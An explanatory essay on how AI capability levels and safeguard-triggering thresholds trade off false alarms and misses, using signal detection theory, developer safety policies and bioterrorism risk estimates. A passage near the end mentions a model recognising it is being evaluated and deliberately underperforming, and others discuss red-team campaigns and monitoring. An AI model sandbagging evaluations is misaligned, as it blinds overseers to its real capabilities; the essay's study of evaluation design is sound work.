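# Error costs in AI capability levels and safeguard triggers

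## Two uses of an AI capability level, and the errors each can make

An AI capability level is a named point on a scale of what AI systems can do. Researchers use *descriptive levels* to describe progress, so that a phrase like "expert performance" means the same thing across papers. These levels do not by themselves require any action. Developers and governments use *safeguard triggers* to decide when a model needs protections, such as filters on its answers or tighter security for the files that contain it. A safeguard trigger is a capability threshold that requires a developer or government to add protections once a model meets it, or once nobody can rule out that it does.

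A single test result can serve both purposes. Suppose a developer gives a new model a written exam in laboratory virology, and the model outscores 99% of the trained virologists who took it. A researcher who keeps a scale of AI progress has to decide whether the model has reached the level for top-percentile performance. A safety officer at the company has to decide whether to switch on filters against help with biological weapons. The score is relevant to both decisions but can't settle either, because it may overstate the model's ability if the questions leaked into the training data, or understate it if the testers prompted the model badly. If the researcher awards the level and the model then fumbles ordinary laboratory questions, readers will trust the scale a little less. If the safety officer leaves the filters off and the model really can guide a novice through making a pathogen,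 people may die. The researcher could therefore reasonably want more proof before awarding the level than the safety officer wants before switching on the filters.

### Scales that describe

The best-known descriptive scale is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most mental work. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the scale's six levels, which run from no AI at Level 0 to superhuman AI, which outperforms every human, at Level 5. Developers did not have to do anything when a system moved up a level. Level 4, Virtuoso, requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues graded breadth separately from depth, so they rated the game-playing programs Deep Blue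 and AlphaGo as Virtuoso in a narrow field, while no general system had reached that level.

Google researchers have since built on that scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats it as a first step and adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that a general system should match. Its stated motive is that a lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to write good rules. Policymakers are therefore among the intended readers, which affects how much harm a wrong description can do.

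Two proposals from late 2025 borrow the idea of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use, and attach pass marks to each rung. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a system earns the label "Self-Improving AI" only if, among other conditions, it keeps improving in at least one domain for seven consecutive days. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families, for example reasoning, learning, memory, tool use and social interaction. A model's score in a family is its *worst* result on any set of tests in that family:

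$$F_f(\pi) = \inf_{\mathcal{B} \in \mathcal{B}_f} F(\pi, \mathcal{B})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $f$ the family and $\mathcal{B}$ a set of tests. The model reaches a level only if it clears that level's threshold in every family. Such a rule rarely gives a model a level it doesn't merit, but it also denies the level to some that do. If a model that merits the level has an independent 95% chance of clearing the threshold in each of five families, it clears all five only about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$), so nearly one in four such models would miss the level.

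### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the safety policies of at least a dozen developers. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines a capability threshold as a level of ability that would pose severe risk and "require new robust mitigations". The requirement for new mitigations distinguishes a level that triggers safeguards from one that only ranks ability.

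Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists its thresholds beside the protections it plans for each. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans at least its ASL-3 filters, access controls and security measures for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy also recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations alone, so only the company's own plans work as a trigger.

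The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before deploying a model that reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. The following month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Critical threshold to a new model.

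Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, which call for the company's most rigorous safeguards. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind (2025) added lower Tracked Capability Levels, effective April 17, 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these start a proportionate process of assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level.

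The two uses, describing a model and triggering safeguards, have not always had separate names. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, defined capability levels together with the protections each required, and called the protections "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). The term also referred to models, so calling something an ASL-3 model both described it and prescribed its treatment. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term to the safeguards and introduced "Capability Thresholds" as a separate idea. In the same revision, it changed a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help, from a trigger into a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first considered, did not require ASL-3 protections.

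Even with separate names, the two uses can produce different answers from the same evidence. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Among other conditions, the company must observe *or expect* a doubling in the pace of AI progress that research automation plausibly explains. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner observes, both statements can be true. The system card describes one model, while the filing gives Anthropic's judgement about where its research is heading. A reader who took the filing as a description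 of Mythos 5.2 would have credited the model with an ability that Anthropic did not think it had.

### The four outcomes

Anyone who applies a threshold answers yes or no to a factual question, and either answer can be right or wrong. Statisticians know these four possible outcomes from signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise.

| Outcome | For a descriptive level | For a safeguard trigger |
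|---|---|---|
| **Correct detection:** the model has the capability and the verdict is yes | The scale records a real ability | Protections cover a real hazard |
| **Miss (false negative):** the model has it and the verdict is no | The scale understates progress | A hazardous model runs without the protections it needs |
| **False alarm (false positive):** the model lacks it and the verdict is yes | The scale credits an ability that is not there, and loses credibility when people notice | Developer and users pay for protection against a hazard the model does not pose |
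| **Correct rejection:** the model lacks it and the verdict is no | The rung stays empty, as it should | The developer adds nothing and the public loses nothing |

It can be hard to tell which row a case belongs in. If a developer switches on filters and no attack follows, the filters may have prevented one, or the model may never have been able to help an attacker. Outsiders who can reach only the filtered model cannot easily tell which is true. A descriptive award is easier to challenge, because anyone with access to the model can run new tests and publish a contrary result.

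A verdict can also be correct when the threshold is in the wrong place. If a model had reached the old autonomous-replication threshold while it was still a trigger for ASL-3, the detection would have been correct, but activating ASL-3 would have been unnecessary on Anthropic's later view. *Over-triggering*, which means activating safeguards more often or more broadly than the hazard warrants, therefore has at least two sources: mistaken verdicts about models and thresholds set too low. Better tests correct only the mistaken verdicts. In 2024, Anthropic gave a related reason for no longer relying on tests fixed in advance, which it said could miss emerging risks or be "overly conservative" relative to the threshold that mattered.

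Sometimes the threshold itself is unclear. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its wording on automated research to address the case where AI progress holds steady or slows but would have been far slower without AI tools. The company decided that this does not count as dramatic acceleration, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the revised wording, a yes verdict in that case would be a false alarm. Someone who read the earlier wording as covering that case would have called the same verdict a correct detection, even though the models had not changed.

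### Errors about a model and errors about a request

Each verdict in the table applies to a whole model, and a wrong one is a *model-level error*. Once a trigger has fired, some safeguards also assess individual requests, and a wrong assessment is a *request-level error*.

For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers, programs that read a user's prompt and the model's answer and intervene if the exchange looks dangerous. In October 2024, the company described plans, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), for classifiers that update their score while the model is answering, backed by slower monitors for closer analysis. After the company has assessed a model once, such a classifier may score an enormous number of exchanges.

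Suppose the company judged the model's capabilities correctly, and the model receives a million requests, ten of them from people who intend harm. A classifier that stops 95% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless ones will catch nine or ten of the harmful requests and block about 5,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, and real rates vary with the system. A biology teacher whose request is blocked has a fair complaint about the classifier, but the complaint is not evidence that the model was safe without one. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users, which reduces this kind of error without reassessing what the model can do.

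Activating safeguards can also be a false alarm even when the safeguards work perfectly. A developer might activate them for a model that could never have helped anyone build a weapon, and the classifier might then separate malicious requests from innocent ones without a mistake. The safeguards would still take resources to run. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new monitoring of training and evaluations at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). The monitoring uses that extra compute however accurate it is.

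A classifier that misses one harmful request may still stop the next. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a model is harmless and never installs the classifier, that safeguard stops no harmful requests at all. This is one reason to examine misses at the model level with particular care.

Request-level errors include mistakes about the actions of AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. OpenAI's monitoring system sends staff a highest-priority alert when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In effect, OpenAI has decided that pausing a single activity unnecessarily is better than letting a real breach continue. That preference may not suit a decision about an entire model, where the pause might mean postponing a release.

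### Which error each use should guard against

The virology example suggests a simple rule: descriptive levels should guard against false positives, and safeguard triggers should guard against false negatives. Under this rule, the *cutoff*, the strength of evidence above which someone awards a level or activates a safeguard, would be high for descriptions and low for triggers. The same test result could then justify activating safeguards for a model without justifying awarding it a level.

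The rule is plausible, but it rests on assumptions about the consequences of each error that can be wrong. A description that lags behind the facts can do harm if legislators rely on it to decide when to act. The use of a level can also change. GovAI notes that developers' safety frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a legislature attached duties to a level on a descriptive scale, failing to recognize that a system had reached that level would become as harmful as missing a safeguard trigger, even though the scale itself had not changed.

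False alarms on the trigger side can be dangerous as well as expensive. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses to add protections while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. In July 2026 the company wrote that this had not yet happened. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of its new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. This only partly tests the argument, because the company paused release but not development. If the argument is right, an unnecessary pause can itself reduce safety, and that harm should be weighed against the harm from a miss.

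The cost of a false positive also depends on the response it triggers. A Tracked Capability Level at Google DeepMind leads to a proportionate response, which may be modest, while OpenAI's High threshold can hold back a product. A standard result in decision theory converts the *error-cost ratio*, the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, into a cutoff for acting. Two triggers for the same hazard can have very different ratios, so a developer could reasonably start extra testing on evidence too weak to justify stopping a release.

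## Calculating the cutoff from the costs of error

Suppose a safety officer has read a model's test results and thinks there is a probability $q$ that the model has a dangerous capability. If the officer switches on the safeguards, there is a probability $1-q$ that this is a false positive, so the expected cost of error is $(1-q)\,C_{FP}$, where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive. If the officer leaves them off, the expected cost of error is $q\,C_{FN}$, where $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a false negative. Switching them on is cheaper when $q\,C_{FN} > (1-q)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

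$$q > p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The cutoff $p^*$ depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If the two errors cost the same, $p^*$ is 50%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the officer should act on any probability above 1%. A researcher who keeps a descriptive scale can use the same formula. If wrongly awarding a level costs nine times as much as wrongly withholding it, the researcher should award it only when the probability passes 90%.

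*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes this cutoff for security operations centres, where analysts decide which automated warnings to investigate. The cutoff replaces the usual default of 50%, which makes sense only if both errors cost the same. The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the cases rated at 10% should turn out to be real. Perhaps because calibration is never perfect, the paper adds a safety rule that analysts should also escalate highly uncertain alerts with probabilities slightly below the cutoff.

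Both costs are differences between outcomes. $C_{FP}$ is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection, and $C_{FN}$ is how much worse a miss is than a correct detection. This matters for safeguards because a correct detection isn't free: the developer still pays for the safeguard, which may not stop everything. Say the safeguard costs $C$ and prevents a share $e$ of the loss $L$ that the developer should expect from leaving a capable model unprotected. A false alarm wastes $C$. A miss forgoes the saving $eL$ but also spares the developer the expense $C$, so $C_{FN} = eL - C$. The cutoff becomes

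$$p^* = \frac{C}{C + (eL - C)} = \frac{C}{eL}$$

If a safeguard costs 10 million dollars and prevents half of an expected loss of 2 billion, the cutoff is 10/1,000, or 1%. A safeguard at the same price that prevented only 5% of the loss would have a cutoff of 10%. If a safeguard costs more than the expected loss it would prevent, $p^*$ exceeds 100% and the developer should not use it at all. These figures are invented, and real ones are much harder to get. The expected loss $L$ is an average that already allows for the chance that nobody misuses the model, so it can be far smaller than the damage from a successful attack.

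### From a probability to a test score

Testers observe a score and have to infer $q$ from it. The standard tool for this is signal detection theory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets*, the psychologist borrowed the theory from Second World War radar experts and adapted it to human decisions. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, dates the earliest papers to 1954 and calls the 1966 textbook by David Green and Swets the classic summary. That book, *Signal detection theory and psychophysics*, applies the theory to the human senses.

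In Landy's introductory example, an observer on a foggy street hears what might be footsteps and sees what might be a figure. The theory treats all this evidence as a single number. The number varies from one occasion to the next, even if the street hasn't changed, but it tends to be higher when someone is there. A middling value could come from an empty street or an occupied one, so the observer needs a rule for when to say someone is there.

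For an AI model, the number might be the score on a set of virology tests. The scores form one bell curve for models that lack the capability and another, further to the right, for models that have it. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the test's *discriminability*, written $d'$. At $d' = 0$ the test is worthless, because both kinds of model score alike. At $d' = 2$ the curves still overlap, with about 16% of capable models scoring below the midpoint between the averages and about 16% of the others scoring above it.

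To interpret a score $x$, a tester compares how readily each kind of model would produce it. The *likelihood ratio* is the height of the capable models' curve at $x$ divided by the height of the other curve. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the model has the capability:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \text{likelihood ratio}(x) \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the *prior probability*, the probability of the capability before anyone saw the score. The cost rule, written in odds, is to act when $q/(1-q)$ exceeds $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$. Putting the two together, the tester should say yes when the likelihood ratio exceeds

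$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit this rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. A rare capability raises $\beta$, and an expensive miss lowers it. When the two bell curves have the same width, a little algebra turns $\beta$ into a cutoff $c$ on the score itself:

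$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

The term $d'/2$ is the midpoint between the two averages, where both kinds of model are equally likely to produce the score. The other term moves the cutoff above the midpoint if $\beta$ is greater than 1 and below it if $\beta$ is less than 1.

### A level and a trigger on the same test

Suppose a test has $d' = 2$ and is scaled so that models without the capability average 0 and models with it average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 20% of the tested models have the capability, so the prior odds against it are 4 to 1. A researcher uses the test to award a descriptive level and treats a false award as nine times as bad as a missed one. A safety officer uses it to trigger safeguards and treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

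For the researcher, $\beta = 4 \times 9 = 36$, and the score cutoff is $1 + \ln(36)/2$, or about 2.79. For the officer, $\beta = 4/99$, or about 0.04, and the score cutoff is about −0.60. This is below the average score of a model that lacks the capability.

| | Descriptive level | Safeguard trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false positive : cost of a false negative | 9 : 1 | 1 : 99 |
| Probability cutoff, $p^*$ | 90% | 1% |
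| Likelihood-ratio cutoff, $\beta$ | 36 | 0.04 |
| Score cutoff, $c$ | 2.79 | −0.60 |
| Share of capable models that get a yes | 21% | 99.5% |
| Share of other models that get a yes | 0.3% | 73% |
| Probability of the capability after a yes | 95% | 25.5% |
| Probability of the capability after a no | 16% | 0.4% |

A model that scores 1.5 has about a 40% chance of having the capability. The officer should switch on its safeguards and the researcher should withhold the level, and neither is making a mistake. About 74% of the models in the example fall between the two cutoffs, so they get safeguards but not the level.

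If the officer used the researcher's cutoff, 79% of the capable models would run without safeguards, and the officer's expected cost of error would be about 23 times what it is at the officer's own cutoff. If the researcher used the officer's cutoff, the researcher's expected cost of error would be about 30 times what it is at the researcher's own cutoff, mostly from assigning the level to models that haven't reached it.

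Early HIV blood tests are an example of a borrowed cutoff. Swets and colleagues describe how manufacturers set the cutoffs when blood banks were using the tests to screen donations. Clinicians later used the same tests to diagnose people, but the cutoffs stayed the same. Swets and colleagues thought they should have changed somewhat, because wrongly discarding a pint of blood does much less harm than putting a healthy person through further HIV testing.

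For an observer who hears only yes or no, the researcher's and the officer's decisions are very different evidence about the model. When the researcher awards the level, the probability that the model has the capability rises from 20% to about 95%. When the officer activates the safeguards, it rises only to about 25.5%. Roughly three in four activations therefore involve a model that lacks the capability, so an activation does not prove that a model is dangerous. A decision to withhold the level lowers the probability only from 20% to 16%, while a decision to leave the safeguards off is rather strong evidence that the model is harmless.

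A positive result can also be weak evidence because the condition is rare. Swets and colleagues cite a calculation for a company that screened its employees for HIV when about 0.3% of them had the virus. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive follow-up had only a 13% probability of being infected, so about six out of seven such employees would have been wrongly told that they had HIV.

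The officer's test also reduces the average cost of errors only modestly. If a false alarm costs one unit, skipping the test and putting safeguards on every model costs an average of 0.80 units per model, all from false alarms. Using the test with the best cutoff lowers the average to 0.67. A developer in this position might reasonably ask whether the test is worth running for this decision, or whether to spend the money on a better one.

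### What moves the cutoffs

The officer's 73% false alarm rate depends heavily on the assumption that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs only ten times as much, the score cutoff rises to 0.54 and the false alarm rate falls to about 29%, but the officer misses about 7% of capable models, up from 0.5%.

Changing the cutoff on a fixed test always involves this kind of trade-off. Swets and colleagues illustrate it with mammograms. Radiologists who call for follow-up whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and raise false alarms for 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the cutoff to 2%, they might find 95 of every 100 cancers but raise false alarms for 50 of every 100 healthy women.

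A better test can reduce both errors. With $d' = 3$ and the cost ratio still at 99, the officer's false alarm rate falls to about 33% while the miss rate stays at about 0.5%. The researcher can now award the level to 62% of the models that merit it, up from 21%. The distance between the two score cutoffs, which equals $\ln(9 \times 99)/d'$, shrinks from 3.4 standard deviations to 2.3. The prior does not appear in this formula, so the researcher and the officer would need cutoffs just as far apart even if they agreed about how common the capability is.

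A test that flags most dangerous AI models provides little evidence unless it rarely flags acceptable ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the likelihood-ratio rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If the same campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third.

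Adding questions is a slow way to reach the same point. Kaur considers a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts, on which a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. It would take about 4,400 harmless answers to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign of the discriminating kind.

Kaur also converts the error-cost ratio into a required number of prompts. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is dangerous, and who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should release the model only if the results cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. If the dangerous rate is one harmful answer in a hundred prompts and the acceptable rate is half that, 915 prompts without a harmful answer are enough. If the dangerous rate is one in ten thousand, the regulator needs 92,097. The largest of the eight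 test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. For rare harms, then, a benchmark result with no harmful answers can't justify leaving safeguards off when an unsafe deployment is so much worse than a delay, and the developer needs other evidence.

The cutoff also depends on the prior, which can work against the costs. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where the harm from a missed bomb favors searching on slight suspicion, but bombs are so rare that nearly all such suspicions are wrong. In the worked example, if only 1% of models had the capability, that rarity would exactly cancel the officer's 99-to-1 cost ratio. The cutoff would return to the midpoint, which would miss 16% of capable models and flag 16% of the others. Swets and colleagues make a similar point about cracks in aircraft wings. Comparing lives with money favors a low cutoff, but cracks are so rare that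 inspectors using one would ground an unworkable number of sound planes.

### Capping the miss rate when nobody can price a miss

The rules so far need a number for the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, and people may not agree on one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that some stakeholders will more readily tolerate unnecessarily burdensome audits, while others will more readily tolerate dangerous companies escaping scrutiny. Neyman and Pearson (1933) founded an approach to statistical testing that does not need this number. In *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference* (1962), Egon Pearson recalled their conclusion that sure numerical values were too rarely available to build on. They instead used only probabilities they could relate to frequencies, and left a gap in the mathematics for intuitive judgement.

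Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the decision-maker sets a maximum rate for the worse error and then makes the other error as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) recommends this approach when people cannot agree on the costs or find it morally unacceptable to weigh costs against benefits. Its example is cancer diagnosis, where the error to cap is telling a sick patient that they are healthy.

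In the worked example, an officer who caps the miss rate at 5% should set the score cutoff at about 0.36, and will then activate safeguards for 36% of the models that lack the capability. With a cap of 1%, the cutoff drops to −0.33 and the false alarm rate rises to 63%. To set the cutoff this way, the officer needs only the distribution of scores among capable models, not a prior or a cost ratio.

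For a safeguard trigger, the null hypothesis should be that the model *has* the capability, so that the capped error is leaving safeguards off for a capable model. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the long-standing convention in statistical testing of capping the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis, usually at 5%. Scientists normally take "there is no effect" as the null. An officer who did the same would start from "this model lacks the capability" and cap false alarms at 5%. On the example's test, safeguards would then stay off for 36% of capable models.

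A cap still implies a cost ratio, which depends on the prior. The 5% cap gives the same cutoff as a ratio of about 14.5 to 1 at a prior of 20%, and about 69 to 1 at a prior of 5%. Someone who finds the second ratio absurd should probably not insist on a 5% cap when the capability is that rare. Calculating the implied ratio is a quick and useful check on any cap that a committee chose because it sounded strict.

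Testers also need enough models known to be capable to show that the miss rate is within the cap. Suppose they have $n$ such models and set the cutoff at the lowest score among them. The chance that the true miss rate still exceeds a cap $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To keep that chance below 5%, they need at least 59 models for a 5% cap and 299 for a 1% cap. Tong and colleagues give 59 as the minimum for a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. They point out that a widely used lung cancer dataset has only 31 patients with the rarer of its two cancers.

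Tong and colleagues avoid the minimum sample size by assuming that the scores follow bell curves, which lets them estimate the cutoff from fewer cases. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which is hard to check because a cap on misses depends on the low tail of the curve, where a small sample has few cases. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proposes a more cautious method that caps both kinds of error and can return "undecided" instead of yes or no. If there are too few known cases of either kind, it returns "undecided" for everything, and the developer must still decide whether to switch on the safeguards.

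### Continuous capabilities, disputed priors and too few models

The worked example assumes that a model either has the capability or lacks it, but real models help with laboratory work to varying degrees. For models near the threshold, no test can keep both errors rare. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that if a test caps the rate of one error at $\alpha$, the rate of the other typically approaches $1-\alpha$ as cases get closer to the boundary.

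In the example, suppose a model's average score equals its true ability, the danger threshold is 2, and the cutoff is 0.36, which misses 5% of models exactly on the threshold. The officer will activate safeguards for 36% of models with an ability of 0, 74% of those with an ability of 1, and 94% of those with an ability of 1.9. Activations at 1.9 are technically false alarms, but a model at 1.9 is presumably almost as hazardous as one at 2, so these errors should have a very low cost. Statisticians usually handle this by ignoring cases within a chosen distance of the threshold. Letting the cost of each error grow with distance from the threshold would be more accurate, but the officer would then have to estimate a whole curve of costs, when even two numbers are hard to agree on.

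Capability also rises from one model to the next, so a single verdict matters less than when testers notice that AI has crossed the danger threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this process with tests that detect dangers imperfectly and become less sensitive beyond a certain level. Testers miss the crossing about 10% of the time in the scenario with the better detection rate and 40% of the time in the other. If tests stop picking up what newer models can do, a cutoff that suits today's tests can become too high without anyone changing it.

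Priors are open to dispute for a related reason. The 20% in the example assumes that the model is a random draw from a pool in which one in five is capable. A new frontier model isn't a random draw from earlier models, because its developer built it to outdo them. One expert might start from the fact that no previous model had the capability, and another from the fact that the last one came close. If the first expert's prior is 5%, the officer's score cutoff is 0.17 and the false alarm rate is 43%. If the second's is 50%, the cutoff is −1.30 and the false alarm rate is 90%. The experts would still agree about many models, since both would activate safeguards at any score above 0.17 and neither would below −1.30. It makes sense to calculate the cutoff at both ends of the plausible range first, and to argue about the prior only if the score lands between the two cutoffs.

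The shortage of known cases affects every number in the example, including $d'$. Testers estimate $d'$ from the share of capable models that pass the test and the share of other models that pass it. If they have five capable models and all five pass, the formula returns an infinite $d'$. Landy describes a common correction that adds half a case to every cell of the results table, which makes the estimated pass rate 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%. With so few cases, the reported miss rate depends largely on this correction.

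Kaur proposes using a positive control, a model known to have the capability, to measure how often the test procedure detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and without it outsiders can't tell how much to trust a negative result. Even a reported rate will overstate the chance of detecting the capability in the model under test if that model recognises that it is being evaluated and deliberately does badly. Using several control models derived from the same parent also probably provides less evidence than their number suggests, because a procedure that works on one is likely to work on the others.

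The formulas minimise *average* cost, so a decision-maker who especially fears the worst outcomes may want a different cutoff. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) proves that the best cutoff always rises with the relative cost of false alarms, but finds no simple rule for risk aversion. Greater aversion to extreme losses lowers the cutoff if misses cause most of the worst losses and raises it if false alarms do. For a biological weapons trigger, misses presumably cause most of them, so the average-cost cutoff is too high for a cautious officer. Where an unnecessary pause could also have grave consequences, it is less clear whether caution should lower the cutoff or raise it.

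Professionals who set the cutoff by judgement face the same problems. Landy reports that when experimenters change the payoffs or the priors, people usually move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. Different people may also apply very different cutoffs without knowing it. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians look for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using electrical eddy currents. The Air Force had given them no common cutoff, and Swets and colleagues report that their false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, so some technicians called nearly every uncracked specimen cracked.

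## Estimating the cost of a missed hazard

To use the cutoff $C/(eL)$, a developer has to estimate $L$, the expected loss from leaving a capable model unprotected, and $e$, the share of that loss a safeguard would prevent. It can do this by naming a threat, then estimating how much the model would raise the threat's probability, how much damage the threat would cause, and how much of that damage the safeguard would prevent. Biological weapons are a good example because forecasters have published estimates for most of these quantities.

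### From a capability to an expected loss

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) starts with the threat of one person or a very small group making a virus and causing an epidemic. This leaves out states, anthrax and chemical weapons, so a developer would have to add separate estimates for those to get the full $L$.

In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security judges would rate satisfactory. Righetti converts these effects into an annual probability of an epidemic by estimating how many people could make a virus without being stopped, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often a release would become an epidemic. The number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold,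 from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. The probability rises less because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

Righetti uses natural epidemics to estimate that an attack would kill about 2.5 million people if it caused an epidemic. With that figure, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value Righetti takes from a US government agency, the extra 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion a year, not counting economic damage. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimate, and their median was lower, at 8,000 deaths a year.

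In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That increase implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, or 30,000 if a typical epidemic killed the 2.5 million people that Righetti assumes. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

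A high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can help a beginner at the laboratory bench. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Among novices with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had mid-2025 language models. The median forecaster had predicted 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with models. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. This isn't quite a revision of the institute's earlier figure, because the panel was different and the definition also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion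 in damage.

The trial is weak evidence that the models were harmless. Only about nine people succeeded in total, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also points out that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Parry and colleagues therefore also asked what a more worrying result would mean. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory skill would thus roughly double the risk, so a developer that multiplied the baseline risk by the gain in skill would overestimate $L$.

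The last step is to estimate what the safeguard would prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median risk estimate was 1.25%, compared with a 0.3% baseline. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and if the law also required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about 89% of the increase. A developer can't use 89% as the value of $e$ for its own filters, because the forecast doesn't separate their effect from that of DNA screening.

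Suppose a developer's filters would prevent half of Righetti's $100 billion and cost $100 million a year. The cutoff is 0.1/50, or 0.2%. Righetti's range for the extra damage runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion a year, which puts the cutoff between 0.02% and 2%. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has the capability, it should switch on the filters whatever the true damage is within that range. For a postponed release that costs $5 billion and prevents the same share of the damage, the cutoff could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, so the developer would need a better estimate before deciding.

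Righetti's central figures are medians, but the formula requires the mean, which gives more weight to the worst outcomes. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths in the main scenario is 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, a common choice for quantities that vary this widely, the mean is about four times the median. Using the median would therefore set the cutoff about four times too high.

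### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Anyone who trusted such estimates could write a safety rule directly in terms of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, whereas a capability threshold refers only to what a model can do. US aviation uses a risk threshold for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, which must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

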